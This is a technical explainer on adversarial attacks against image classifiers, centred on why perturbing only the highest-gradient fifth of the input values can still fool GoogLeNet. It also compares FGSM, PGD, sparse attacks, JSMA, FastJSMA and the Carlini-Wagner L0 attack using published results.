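# Adversarial attacks that change only the highest-gradient pixels, and whether adversarial noise follows a fixed distribution

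## How an attacker uses the gradient to change an image

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. The classic target is an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture a label such as "zebra" or "stop sign". The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input to a model that has already been trained.

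Researchers call the difference between the altered image and the original the *perturbation*, or adversarial noise. The word "noise" is slightly misleading, because the attacker computes the perturbation, usually from the derivatives of the classifier under attack. The best-known method changes every part of the image by the same small amount, but an attack can succeed with fewer changes. In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) fooled the classifier GoogLeNet by changing only the fifth of the input with the largest derivatives. This section starts with the best-known method because the selective attack relies on the same reasoning.

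### From an image to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has three numbers at every location, one each for red, green and blue. Here a *pixel* means one location with all its colour channels, and an *input value* means one channel of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 224 by 224 colour image has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 input values. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small images in ten classes, have 1,024 pixels and 3,072 input values. Many papers use "pixel" for both, so the same pixel count can mean three times as many input values in one paper as in another.

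The network uses these numbers to compute one score per class, called a *logit*, and the label is the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, if the true class scores 2.0 and the other two score 1.0 and 0.1, their probabilities are about 66%, 24% and 10%.

Two quantities measure how well the network is doing on this image. The *loss* is the quantity that training reduces. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability, and here the loss is about 0.42. The *margin* is the true class's score minus the highest other score, here 1.0. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) defines an attack as successful exactly when it makes the margin negative. Attackers often change the image to increase the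 loss, then check the margin, because the loss can rise considerably while the true class still has the highest score.

Training holds the image fixed and takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's parameters. The attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and takes the derivative with respect to each input value. These derivatives form the *input gradient*. Backpropagation, the same algorithm used in training, computes all 150,528 entries in one backward pass through the network, so the attacker needs little computation to get them. The sign of an entry shows whether to increase or decrease that value to raise the loss. Its magnitude gives the rate at which the loss rises, but only for a very small change.

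### The fast gradient sign method

Write x for the image, L for the loss, g for the input gradient and δ for the perturbation. The attacker wants L(x + δ) to be as large as possible while no input value moves by more than some small ε. Solving this exactly for a deep network is hard. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss by its first-order approximation around x:

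L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Now the problem falls apart into n tiny ones. Each δᵢ appears in one term only, and the limit applies to each δᵢ separately. The largest value that gᵢδᵢ can reach is ε times the absolute value of gᵢ, and it gets there when δᵢ equals +ε for a positive gradient and −ε for a negative one. Hence the whole perturbation is

δ = ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. This is the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM.

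The limit applies to each value separately, so moving one value by the full ε doesn't reduce how far another can move. The best step therefore moves every value with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, even if the gradient is tiny. If the attacker instead has to keep the Euclidean length of δ small, the best first-order step moves each value in proportion to its gradient. If the attacker has to keep the sum of the absolute changes small, the best step changes only the value with the largest gradient until that value reaches 0 or 1, then the value with the next largest.

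For example, suppose a toy classifier with three input values and two classes has a margin of 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1 for the true class. The image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) has a margin of 0.40, so the classifier labels it correctly, with a loss of 0.51. The input gradient is (−1.20, 0.40, −0.20). With ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers the first value, raises the second and lowers the third, which gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.5). The margin is now −0.05, so the classifier labels the changed image incorrectly.

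The three moves reduced the margin by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. They were equally large, but the first caused two thirds of the total reduction because its gradient is six times the third's. The first-order formula predicted a loss of 0.69 and the true loss is 0.72, so the approximation is slightly off even here. It still gave the best possible perturbation, because the margin in this classifier is a linear function of the input and the loss always rises as the margin falls. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, the standard name for this kind of classifier.

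### Why tiny changes add up

With three input values, ε had to be a tenth of the full range, but with 150,528 it can be far smaller. If a linear score has n weights of average size a, FGSM moves the score by ε·a·n, because it pushes every term in the same direction. This total grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. If the weights are all equally large, random changes typically move the score by about ε·a·√n, which for 150,528 values is nearly 400 times less than FGSM does. This is why random noise of the same strength seldom fools a classifier.

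In the original paper, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A deeper network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changing pixels by a quarter of their full range is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. For GoogLeNet, ε = 0.007 was enough to make it misclassify a photograph. That corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

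Goodfellow and colleagues argued from results like these that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. However, many networks are only piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions and the output is an exactly linear function within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the paths from images to their FGSM versions and found that they crossed many such regions, more than paths in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

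Crossing from one linear region to another breaks the strict assumption that a single linear function covers the whole neighbourhood of the image, but FGSM can work with less. The attack only needs most of the gradient's signs to stay right for the length of the step, and a path may cross a hundred regions while its slope hardly changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives some evidence that slopes do stay nearly constant. Along a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial counterpart, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, the score of the wrong class changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. These were small networks, and the endpoints came from the paper's own attack, which makes much smaller changes than FGSM.

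The gradient at the original image becomes a worse guide as the attacker moves farther from that image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that successful perturbations lined up less with this gradient as they grew larger, and some even pointed against it.

### Taking more than one step

An attacker can improve on FGSM by taking a smaller step, computing the gradient again at the new image, and repeating. After each step, the attacker clips any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε. This method, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), has largely replaced FGSM as a test of robustness. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), strongly advises against FGSM for both attack and defence, because its single step relies on the gradient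 at one point to predict the loss across the whole neighbourhood.

DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) has no fixed ε. It treats the classifier as linear at the current image, takes the shortest Euclidean step to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack runs a long numerical optimisation that shrinks the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation while raising the score of a chosen wrong class above the others. It also searches for the best weighting between these two aims.

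Both methods are slower than FGSM but make smaller changes. On GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length, against 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison is slightly unfair to FGSM, which was designed to be fast and to keep the largest single change small, not to minimize Euclidean distance.

### Four ways to measure a perturbation

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how you measure it. Researchers use four measures, called norms and written with an L. The table gives all four for two changes to a three-value image, one that leaves a value unchanged and the FGSM change from the toy example.

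| Norm | What it measures | (0.3, 0, −0.4) | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of entries changed | 2 | 3 |
| L1 | total change, ignoring signs | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The first change is smaller than the second under L0 but larger under the other three measures. (L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 unchanged, but it is usually called one.) FGSM limits the L-infinity norm of the perturbation. None of the four measures matches human vision very well, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge, though they use three of them.

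The L0 count also depends on what is treated as an entry. Changing the red, green and blue values at one location can count as one pixel or three input values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its channels has changed. They do not think an attacker who can alter one colour plane but not another is a meaningful threat. Some earlier work counted channels instead. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) also counts pixels, and calls the alternative "feature sparsity". There is no fixed conversion between the two counts, since 300 changed input values may lie in as few as 100 pixels or as many as 300.

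### Dense and sparse attacks

FGSM is a *dense* attack, which may change every pixel in the image but changes each value only slightly. A *sparse* attack may change at most k pixels, where k is the *pixel budget*, but it can set those pixels to any colour. The attacker must choose the perturbation's *support*, which is the set of pixels it changes, and the new colour of each of those pixels.

The second decision is close to what FGSM already does, but the first is much harder. For a CIFAR-10 image and k = 20, there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ possible supports, far too many to try. The attacker also can't move smoothly from one support to another, because the midpoint between a perturbation that changes 20 pixels and one that changes a different 20 is a perturbation that changes 40, which exceeds the budget. The set of allowed perturbations is therefore non-convex, and PGD works poorly on such sets.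 The steps are also large, since a pixel can go all the way from black to white, and the first-order approximation is reliable only for small ones.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives the image any wrong label. A *targeted* attack must produce a particular wrong label, such as "yield sign" for a picture of a stop sign. FGSM can do either. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with the target treated as the correct label, then changes the image in the direction that lowers that loss. Targeted attacks are harder, and an attacker who has one can always turn it into an untargeted attack by trying every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

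Everything so far has assumed a *white-box* attack, in which the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the labels or confidences the model returns. Such an attacker can still use gradients by training a substitute model on those outputs, attacking the substitute, and submitting the altered images to the original model. This can work because adversarial examples for one model often fool another. An *adaptive* attack is designed with knowledge of a defence around the model, such as a filter that cleans up images before classification.

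### Training against attacks, and keeping score

The most direct defence is *adversarial training*, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean digits and the loss on FGSM versions of them, recomputing the FGSM versions as the network changed. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same size as a control, the error stayed at 86% to 90%.

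Mądry and colleagues generalized the idea as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the allowed perturbation that maximizes the loss, and the outer problem is to find the parameters that minimize this worst-case loss. They used PGD for the inner problem. In 2017 their models kept over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. Those figures are for L-infinity limits and don't establish how accurate the models would be against an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount.

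Figures like these are *robust accuracy*, the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Images that the model misclassified before the attack also count as errors. If a model labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack flips 400 of those, robust accuracy is 55%. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

It also means that robust accuracy can overstate how robust a model is. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports two attacks on the same ImageNet classifier, each with a budget of 50 pixels. Robust accuracy was 40.3% under a black-box random search and 30.5% under a gradient-based attack. Running only the random search would have overstated the model's robustness by about ten points, and a third attack might lower the figure again. A lower bound on robustness requires a *certificate*, a proof that no change within the stated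 budget alters the prediction for a given image.

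## The 2017 experiment and why a fifth of the input can be enough

FGSM moves every input value by the same amount, even where the gradient is so small that the move has almost no effect. Liang and colleagues changed only the 30,000 GoogLeNet input values with the largest gradient magnitudes, leaving most of the input unchanged. They used the same ε as in the full attack, and GoogLeNet still misclassified the image.

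The evidence for this is one sentence and one illustrated example in a paper mainly about detecting adversarial images. The paper gives no success rate over a dataset and no comparison with 30,000 values picked at random, so the example shows that the restricted attack can work, but not how often. Liang and colleagues conclude from it that one can't assume the perturbation follows any particular distribution.

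The paper calls the 30,000 values "input pixels" and puts them at 19.92% of the total. That percentage only makes sense for the image's 150,528 input values, because 30,000 of its 50,176 pixels would be about 60%. The 30,000 values could lie in as few as 10,000 pixels or as many as 30,000. If large gradients fell on the three channels independently, the attack would touch about 24,400 pixels, nearly half the image. It would touch fewer if the three gradients at a pixel tend to be large together. "A fifth of the pixels" is accurate only if the attack changes all three channels of every pixel it touches.

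### How much the largest gradients contribute

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives a general rule for the first-order effect of attacks under different norms. For FGSM, this effect is ε times the sum of the gradient magnitudes. The paper notes that higher-order terms could in principle dominate for any step of finite size, but in its experiments the first-order term dominated.

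Now let the attacker change only a set S of input values. The predicted rise in the loss becomes

ε · (sum of |gᵢ| over the values i in S)

For a given number of values, this sum is largest when S contains the values with the largest gradient magnitudes, so the selection in the 2017 experiment is the best possible to first order. The attacker gives up the sum of the magnitudes in the remaining four fifths, and how much that is depends on how unequal the gradients are.

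If all the magnitudes are equal, the top fifth supplies 20% of the predicted rise. It can't supply less, because the average of the largest values is never below the overall average. At the other extreme, if fewer than a fifth of the values have a nonzero gradient, the top fifth supplies the entire rise.

Suppose instead that the gradients follow a Gaussian distribution, the usual bell curve, centred on zero. The scale cancels out of the ratio, so we can set the standard deviation to 1. The fifth with the largest magnitudes then lies beyond ±z, with a tenth in each tail, which gives z = 1.28. If φ is the density of the curve, the integral of x·φ(x) from z to infinity is just φ(z). The two tails therefore contribute 2φ(z) to the average magnitude, while the whole curve gives 2φ(0), and the share is

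φ(z) / φ(0) = exp(−z²/2) = exp(−1.28²/2) ≈ 0.44

A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than a Gaussian and longer tails. The magnitudes then follow an exponential distribution, whose mean we can set to 1. A fraction exp(−t) of them exceeds any threshold t, so the top fifth starts at t = ln 5, or about 1.61. Those values contribute (1 + t)·exp(−t) to the mean, so the share is

(1 + ln 5) / 5 ≈ 0.52

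These shares are calculated from assumed distributions, not measured on GoogLeNet or taken from the 2017 paper. The table also gives the step size the restricted attack needs to match the predicted effect of full FGSM, and the length of the resulting perturbation.

| Gradients across the image | Share from the top fifth | Step that matches full FGSM | Euclidean length at that step, relative to full FGSM |
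|---|---|---|---|
| All equal in magnitude | 20% | 5.0 ε | 2.24 |
| Gaussian | 44% | 2.3 ε | 1.02 |
| Laplace | 52% | 1.9 ε | 0.86 |

An 8-bit image file can only store whole brightness levels, so if ε is one level, the step must be three levels in the Gaussian case and two in the Laplace case. The last column shows that with Gaussian gradients, changing only a fifth of the input with a larger step to compensate gives a perturbation of almost the same Euclidean length as changing all of it. With Laplace gradients, the perturbation is shorter.

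The training method partly determines how unequal the gradients are. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows a noisy gradient map for ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, after ordinary training and sparse maps after adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) plots gradient magnitudes over 1,000 images for two versions of another network. The adversarially trained version had more values close to zero than the one trained with a penalty on large gradients, and almost all of the difference came from the green channel.

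Sparse gradients would favour the restricted attack. For example, if half the gradients are zero and the rest are Gaussian, the top fifth supplies 70% of the predicted rise. But GoogLeNet had ordinary training, so 44% and 52% are probably better guides. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports heavy-tailed gradient scores for whole pixels, but a heavy tail alone doesn't determine the top fifth's share, because a few very large values may still be a small part of the total.

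### Why half the effect can still change the label

The shares explain why the restricted attack loses much less than four fifths of its strength. Liang and colleagues did not enlarge the step to compensate for the loss, so if GoogLeNet's gradients are roughly Gaussian or Laplace, their attack had only about half the predicted effect of full FGSM. It must have worked because full FGSM would have had much more effect than was needed to change the label.

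The margin makes this easier to see. With two classes, the gradients of the loss and of the margin are proportional, so the same shares apply to both. (With a thousand classes this is only roughly true, and only when one wrong class is well ahead of the others.)

Suppose an image has 150,528 input values and its margin gradients have an average magnitude of 0.02, a figure invented for illustration. With ε = 1/255, full FGSM lowers the margin by 0.02 × 150,528 / 255, or about 11.8. Changing only the fifth of the values whose gradients are largest in magnitude lowers it by about 5.2 if the gradients are Gaussian and 6.2 if they are Laplace. Changing a random fifth lowers it by about 2.4. If the image starts with a margin of 4, the top fifth is enough and a random fifth isn't. Only the full attack works at a margin of 8, while a random fifth is usually enough at a margin of 2.

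In general, the top-fifth attack succeeds at the original ε if full FGSM would lower the margin by at least 2.3 times the necessary amount in the Gaussian case, or 1.9 times in the Laplace case.

Large images make this kind of surplus more likely. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed in their linear argument that the typical weight stays the same size as images get larger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that developers normally start a network with smaller weights when each neuron has more inputs, so the effect grows only with the square root of the number of input values. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image, which by this rule makes the same ε about 7 times as effective. Their proof covers networks before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training, but stronger penalties on the gradient weakened and eventually removed it.

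### A random fifth

A randomly chosen fifth of the input values supplies 20% of the gradient sum on average, whatever the distribution. With 30,000 values and Gaussian or Laplace gradients, the actual share would seldom differ from 20% by more than a few tenths of a percentage point. An attacker limited to a random fifth therefore needs a step five times as large to match full FGSM. Changing the fifth with the largest gradients is 2.2 times as effective as a random choice in the Gaussian case and 2.6 times as effective in the Laplace case.

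Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested attacks that could change only a random subset of the input values. They ran PGD against a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet validation images, drawing a new subset for each image and varying both ε and the share of values in the subset. The success rate depended almost entirely on the product of ε and this share. When they plotted success against the product, the curves for different shares nearly coincided, as they also did for smaller networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

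The partial-sum argument predicts this, and Godfrey and colleagues derive it from a linear classifier in much the same way. They also tested attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the largest change to any single value. Restricting these attacks to some of the values weakens them less, because the attacker can use the full length on the values that remain. Success depends on ε times the square root of the share of values changed, so changing a random fifth needs a step only about 2.2 times as large as changing all of them.

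They also found that success dropped substantially only when the share of values changed fell below about 10%. This can be true even though changing a random fifth carries a fivefold penalty. If the full attack is ten times as strong as it needs to be, changing a random tenth of the values is still enough, and the success rate hardly changes.

The single success in 2017 doesn't show whether the gradient ranking picked good values or the image was easy to attack. If full FGSM had more than five times the strength it needed on that image, practically any 30,000 values would have fooled GoogLeNet. To find out, one would have to run the attack on the same image with the same number of randomly chosen values.

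### When the argument fails

The simplest obstacle is a large margin, which can stop even full FGSM from flipping an image. Liang and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet with 1,209 photographs of zebras, pandas and cabs, and the full attack failed on 270 of them at ε = 1/255 and on 119 at 2/255. With Gaussian or Laplace gradients, the top fifth at 2/255 should be about as strong as the full attack at 1/255, so it should fail on about 270 images instead of 119. At 1/255, the top fifth should fail on more than 270. How many more depends on how many images the full attack only barely flips.

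Flat gradients cause two problems. If the magnitudes are nearly equal, choosing the top fifth is little better than choosing a fifth at random. If the gradients are close to zero everywhere, the formula predicts almost no effect whichever values are changed. This can happen even when the image has adversarial examples nearby, because some defences hide the gradient without making the classifier robust. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes a differentiable classifier and may not explain such cases. They add that attackers have got around these defences by building differentiable approximations of them.

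Strong curvature makes the first-order sum inaccurate. The formula treats each value's contribution as fixed, but in a curved region, changing one value also changes the gradients of the others. A value with a tiny gradient in the original image may then matter a great deal, and changing one with a large gradient may weaken the attack.

How serious this is depends on the size of the step. For an attack that changes a pixel completely, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error of the first-order prediction by half the number of channels times a constant that measures how fast the gradient changes. In the standard argument behind this result, the bound grows with the square of the step. Moving a pixel by 1/255 of the range instead of all of it therefore makes the predicted gain 255 times smaller, but the bound on the error about 65,000 times smaller. So a gradient ranking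 is much safer for steps like those in the 2017 experiment than for turning a few pixels from black to white, although 30,000 small errors can still add up.

### How much of a dense perturbation can go

In *Towards Understanding Pixel Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks for Images*, Zhao, Le and colleagues (2020) ran the kind of controlled comparison that the GoogLeNet example lacks. They generated a full FGSM or PGD perturbation, then kept it on 30%, 50% or 70% of the pixels and erased it from the rest. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers that had no adversarial training.

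They chose the pixels with a second neural network rather than by gradient. This network took the original image and produced a "vulnerability map", a score for every pixel. During training, they sampled pixels at random according to these scores, perturbed only those pixels, and gave the resulting image to the classifier. Training rewarded maps that made the classifier's prediction on this image match its prediction on the fully perturbed one. Picking a pixel is an all-or-nothing choice that has no useful derivative, so they replaced it during training with a smooth approximation.

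For comparison, they also kept the perturbation on the same number of random pixels (averaged over five runs) and on the lowest-scoring pixels. The table gives the classifier's robust accuracy.

| Attack | Pixels kept | Full perturbation | Most vulnerable | Random | Least vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, MNIST | 30% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 83.1% | 97.6% |
| FGSM, MNIST | 50% | 7.7% | 3.6% | 59.2% | 94.0% |
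| PGD, MNIST | 30% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 82.4% | 97.2% |
| PGD, MNIST | 50% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% | 89.5% |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 15.8% | 39.7% | 44.5% | 72.1% |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 50.3% |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 51.4% | 81.8% |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 38.9% |

On MNIST, the choice of pixels matters a lot. With PGD, the best 30% of the perturbation causes nearly all the damage, while the worst 30% causes hardly any. One likely reason is that much of a handwritten digit image is empty background.

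The CIFAR-10 results are more mixed. Half of a PGD perturbation can be erased with little effect on the attack, but erasing a random half works nearly as well as using the learned map to choose, so most of that result comes from the perturbation being stronger than necessary. Its ε was 0.03, nearly eight times the 1/255 that Liang and colleagues used on photographs. Erasing half of an FGSM perturbation weakened the attack more, raising robust accuracy by about ten points even with the best available choice of pixels, and the learned map was only three to five points better than random selection.

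With FGSM on MNIST, erasing half the perturbation made the attack stronger, cutting robust accuracy from 7.7% to 3.6%. Part of the full perturbation was apparently weakening the attack. The partial-sum argument can't explain this, because under it every erased term reduces the effect. The cause is probably curvature, since the step was 0.3 of the full range.

The random controls do fit the linear picture fairly well. If only the product of step and share matters, FGSM on a random 30% of pixels with ε = 0.3 should do about as much as full FGSM with ε = 0.09. The table shows 83.1% robust accuracy for the random 30%. Liang and colleagues ran full FGSM on a different MNIST classifier, and at ε = 0.1 the attack failed on about 90% of the digits. A random 70% corresponds to a full step of 0.21. Zhao and colleagues measured 31.2% robust accuracy for the random 70%, and in Liang and colleagues' experiment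 full FGSM at ε = 0.2 failed on about 43% of the digits. Since the classifiers differ, one shouldn't expect a closer match.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether their map just picked the pixels that the original attack had changed most. For the 50% budget, they divided the Euclidean length of each perturbation by the number of changed pixels. The result was the same for the most and least vulnerable pixels in three of the four combinations of attack and dataset, and larger for the least vulnerable ones with FGSM on MNIST. So the position of the changes mattered, not their size. A map trained on one attack also worked on another. On CIFAR-10 with half the pixels, a map trained on FGSM perturbations brought robust accuracy down to 3.4% when applied to PGD, compared with 3.2% for a map trained on PGD itself.

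These results provide little evidence about ranking pixels by gradient, because a trained network produced the map. An attacker could probably do more with the same pixels than these results show. Zhao and colleagues erased parts of a PGD perturbation computed for the whole image, whereas an attacker who knew the budget from the start could run PGD on the chosen pixels alone.

They wanted to make attacks harder to detect. They trained a simple detector on three features of the classifier's output, then used it to reject any image that looked adversarial before the classifier labelled it. On a mixture of clean and PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 images, the detector and classifier together handled 89.2% correctly, either by rejecting an attacked image or by giving an accepted one the right label. When they kept the PGD perturbation on only half the pixels and retrained the detector on those images,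 the figure fell to 67.2%.

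## Attacks that add or remove pixels in order of gradient

Liang and colleagues ranked the input values only once, using the original photograph. Ranking once is riskier when an attack turns pixels fully black or white, because each large change can alter the gradients of the other pixels. Several attacks therefore change one or two pixels and recompute the gradient before choosing the next ones. Another approach is to perturb the whole image, then remove pixels from the perturbation.

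### JSMA: adding two pixels at a time

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. This targeted attack computes the derivative of every class's output with respect to every input value. These derivatives form the Jacobian, a matrix with 10 rows and 784 columns for an MNIST digit. JSMA uses the Jacobian instead of the loss gradient, which combines all the classes into one number per pixel.

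For pixel i, let aᵢ be the derivative of the target class's output and bᵢ the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The attack brightens pixels, so it needs pixels where aᵢ is positive and bᵢ is negative. The saliency score is

Sᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≤ 0, and Sᵢ = 0 otherwise

Very few pixels meet both conditions, so in practice JSMA scores pairs. It adds up the derivatives of pixels p and q and looks for the pair with the largest value of

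−(aₚ + a_q) · (bₚ + b_q)

among pairs whose first sum is positive and whose second is negative. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither qualifies alone, because the first slightly raises the other classes and the second slightly lowers the target. Together they have sums of 4.5 and −5.9, for a score of about 26.6.

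The attack takes its derivatives from the layer just before the softmax. Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so if the attack used them, bᵢ would equal −aᵢ and the score would reduce to aᵢ². Papernot and colleagues also found that the softmax produced extreme derivatives, which made the ranking less accurate. According to Carlini and Wagner, however, the same group used the softmax output when they later tested JSMA against their own defence.

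After choosing a pair, JSMA sets both pixels to white, permanently removes them from the search and recomputes the Jacobian. The attack stops when the network outputs the target label, the pixel budget is used up, or no pixels are left to change. In the main experiment the budget was 14.5% of the image, or 56 rounds of two pixels. Larger budgets hardly raised the success rate.

Papernot and colleagues attacked 30,000 MNIST digits, trying to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong digits. Of these 270,000 attempts, 97.1% succeeded, and the successful ones changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Each took less than a second. A version that darkened pixels rather than brightened them succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing brightness leaves the network with less information. Having fewer pixels to darken probably also matters, since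 most of an MNIST image is already black.

They also showed altered digits to people recruited online. When the attack had changed at most about 14% of the pixels, people named 90% of the digits correctly, compared with 95% of unaltered ones. Above that level, they named 71% correctly.

JSMA's pair search requires a lot of computation on larger images. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, and the attack scores all of them in every round. JSMA treats colour channels separately, so a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs of input values and a 224 by 224 photograph has about 11.3 billion.

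### FastJSMA: two gradients instead of a Jacobian

*FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, ICCV 2025) proposed a similar ranking that needs neither the full Jacobian nor pixel pairs. The attack is untargeted, so it has to lower the score of the current class and raise the score of any other class. It computes a separate gradient for each of these aims.

The attack computes each gradient with an ordinary backward pass and a made-up label. If the loss is half the squared difference between the network's output and the label, its gradient is a sum of the class derivatives, each weighted by output minus label. If the label is a copy of the output with 1 subtracted from the current class, that class has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, so one backward pass returns only the current class's derivatives.

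This is the "suppression" gradient. The attack can also steer this gradient towards a particular wrong class by adding √N to that class's entry in the label, where N is the number of classes. For the "excitation" gradient, the label is 1 lower for the current class and 1 higher for every other class. FastJSMA divides each gradient by its average magnitude, multiplies the suppression gradient by N, adds the two, and discards pixels whose total is below a threshold. It then changes the highest-ranked pixels that remain. It steers towards the most likely wrong classes one at a time and stops at the first success. If none works, it makes a final attempt without steering towards any class.

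FastJSMA's score differs from JSMA's, although Gao and colleagues call the two mathematically equivalent. JSMA multiplies two quantities and rejects pixels where they have the wrong signs, whereas FastJSMA adds them. FastJSMA's factor of N also gives the suppression gradient ten times the weight of the excitation gradient on CIFAR-10, and a thousand times on ImageNet. Using both gradients does seem to help, at least on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded 36% of the time with suppression alone, 31% with excitation alone and 44% with both.

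The table compares the attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier, with eight changes per image. Weighted JSMA is a 2020 variant that gives less weight to classes the network assigns a low probability.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | Time per image | CIFAR-100 success | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.6% | 0.003 ms | 15.3% | 0.003 ms |
| JSMA, untargeted | 43.8% | 11.8 ms | 43.9% | 61.2 ms |
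| Weighted JSMA | 51.6% | 8.6 ms | 49.8% | 51.1 ms |
| FastJSMA | 44.0% | 0.34 ms | 45.3% | 0.75 ms |

FastJSMA took 2.9% of JSMA's time on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on CIFAR-100. It was not much stronger, though, and weighted JSMA fooled the classifier more often than FastJSMA on both datasets. On ImageNet, JSMA and weighted JSMA ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. FastJSMA took 7.9 milliseconds per image and succeeded on 54.9% of images with 196 pixels, compared with 3.0% for random pixels.

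Some of the saving may come from ranking the pixels less often. The paper describes FastJSMA as changing one pixel per iteration, but its complexity analysis counts only two gradient calculations. The running time also rose only from 0.32 to 0.41 milliseconds when the budget went from 2 pixels to 50. Recomputing both gradients after every pixel should have made the larger budget take many times as long. FastJSMA therefore seems to rank the pixels only once for each wrong class it tries.

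### The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack: taking pixels away

JSMA starts with an unchanged image and adds pixels to the support. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with every pixel in the support and removes those that contribute least. To decide which ones these are, it repeatedly runs their L2 attack, which looks for the perturbation δ that minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared Euclidean length. The function f is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, or zero if the target's score is already the highest. The constant c sets the weight of f. To keep every altered value between 0 and 1, the attack writes it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w, which can be any number.

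Once the L2 attack has found an adversarial image, the L0 attack computes the gradient of f at that image. As *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant* (2023) describes it, the attack multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change already made to that pixel, and removes the pixel with the smallest product. The product estimates how much f would change if the pixel went back to its original value. The gradient alone would be a poor guide, because a pixel with a large gradient can contribute almost nothing if the attack has barely changed it.

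The attack restores that pixel permanently and runs the L2 attack again on the rest, which can take new values to make up for the restored pixel. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last adversarial image it found.

The L2 attack may fail simply because c is too small, so each run begins with a very low c, which favours small perturbations, and doubles it after each unsuccessful try. The run counts as a failure only when c passes a fixed limit.

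Carlini and Wagner describe the final set of changed pixels as minimal but possibly not minimum, since a smaller set of quite different pixels might also work. The set may not even be minimal, because the loop stops after one failed removal without checking whether it could have removed another pixel instead.

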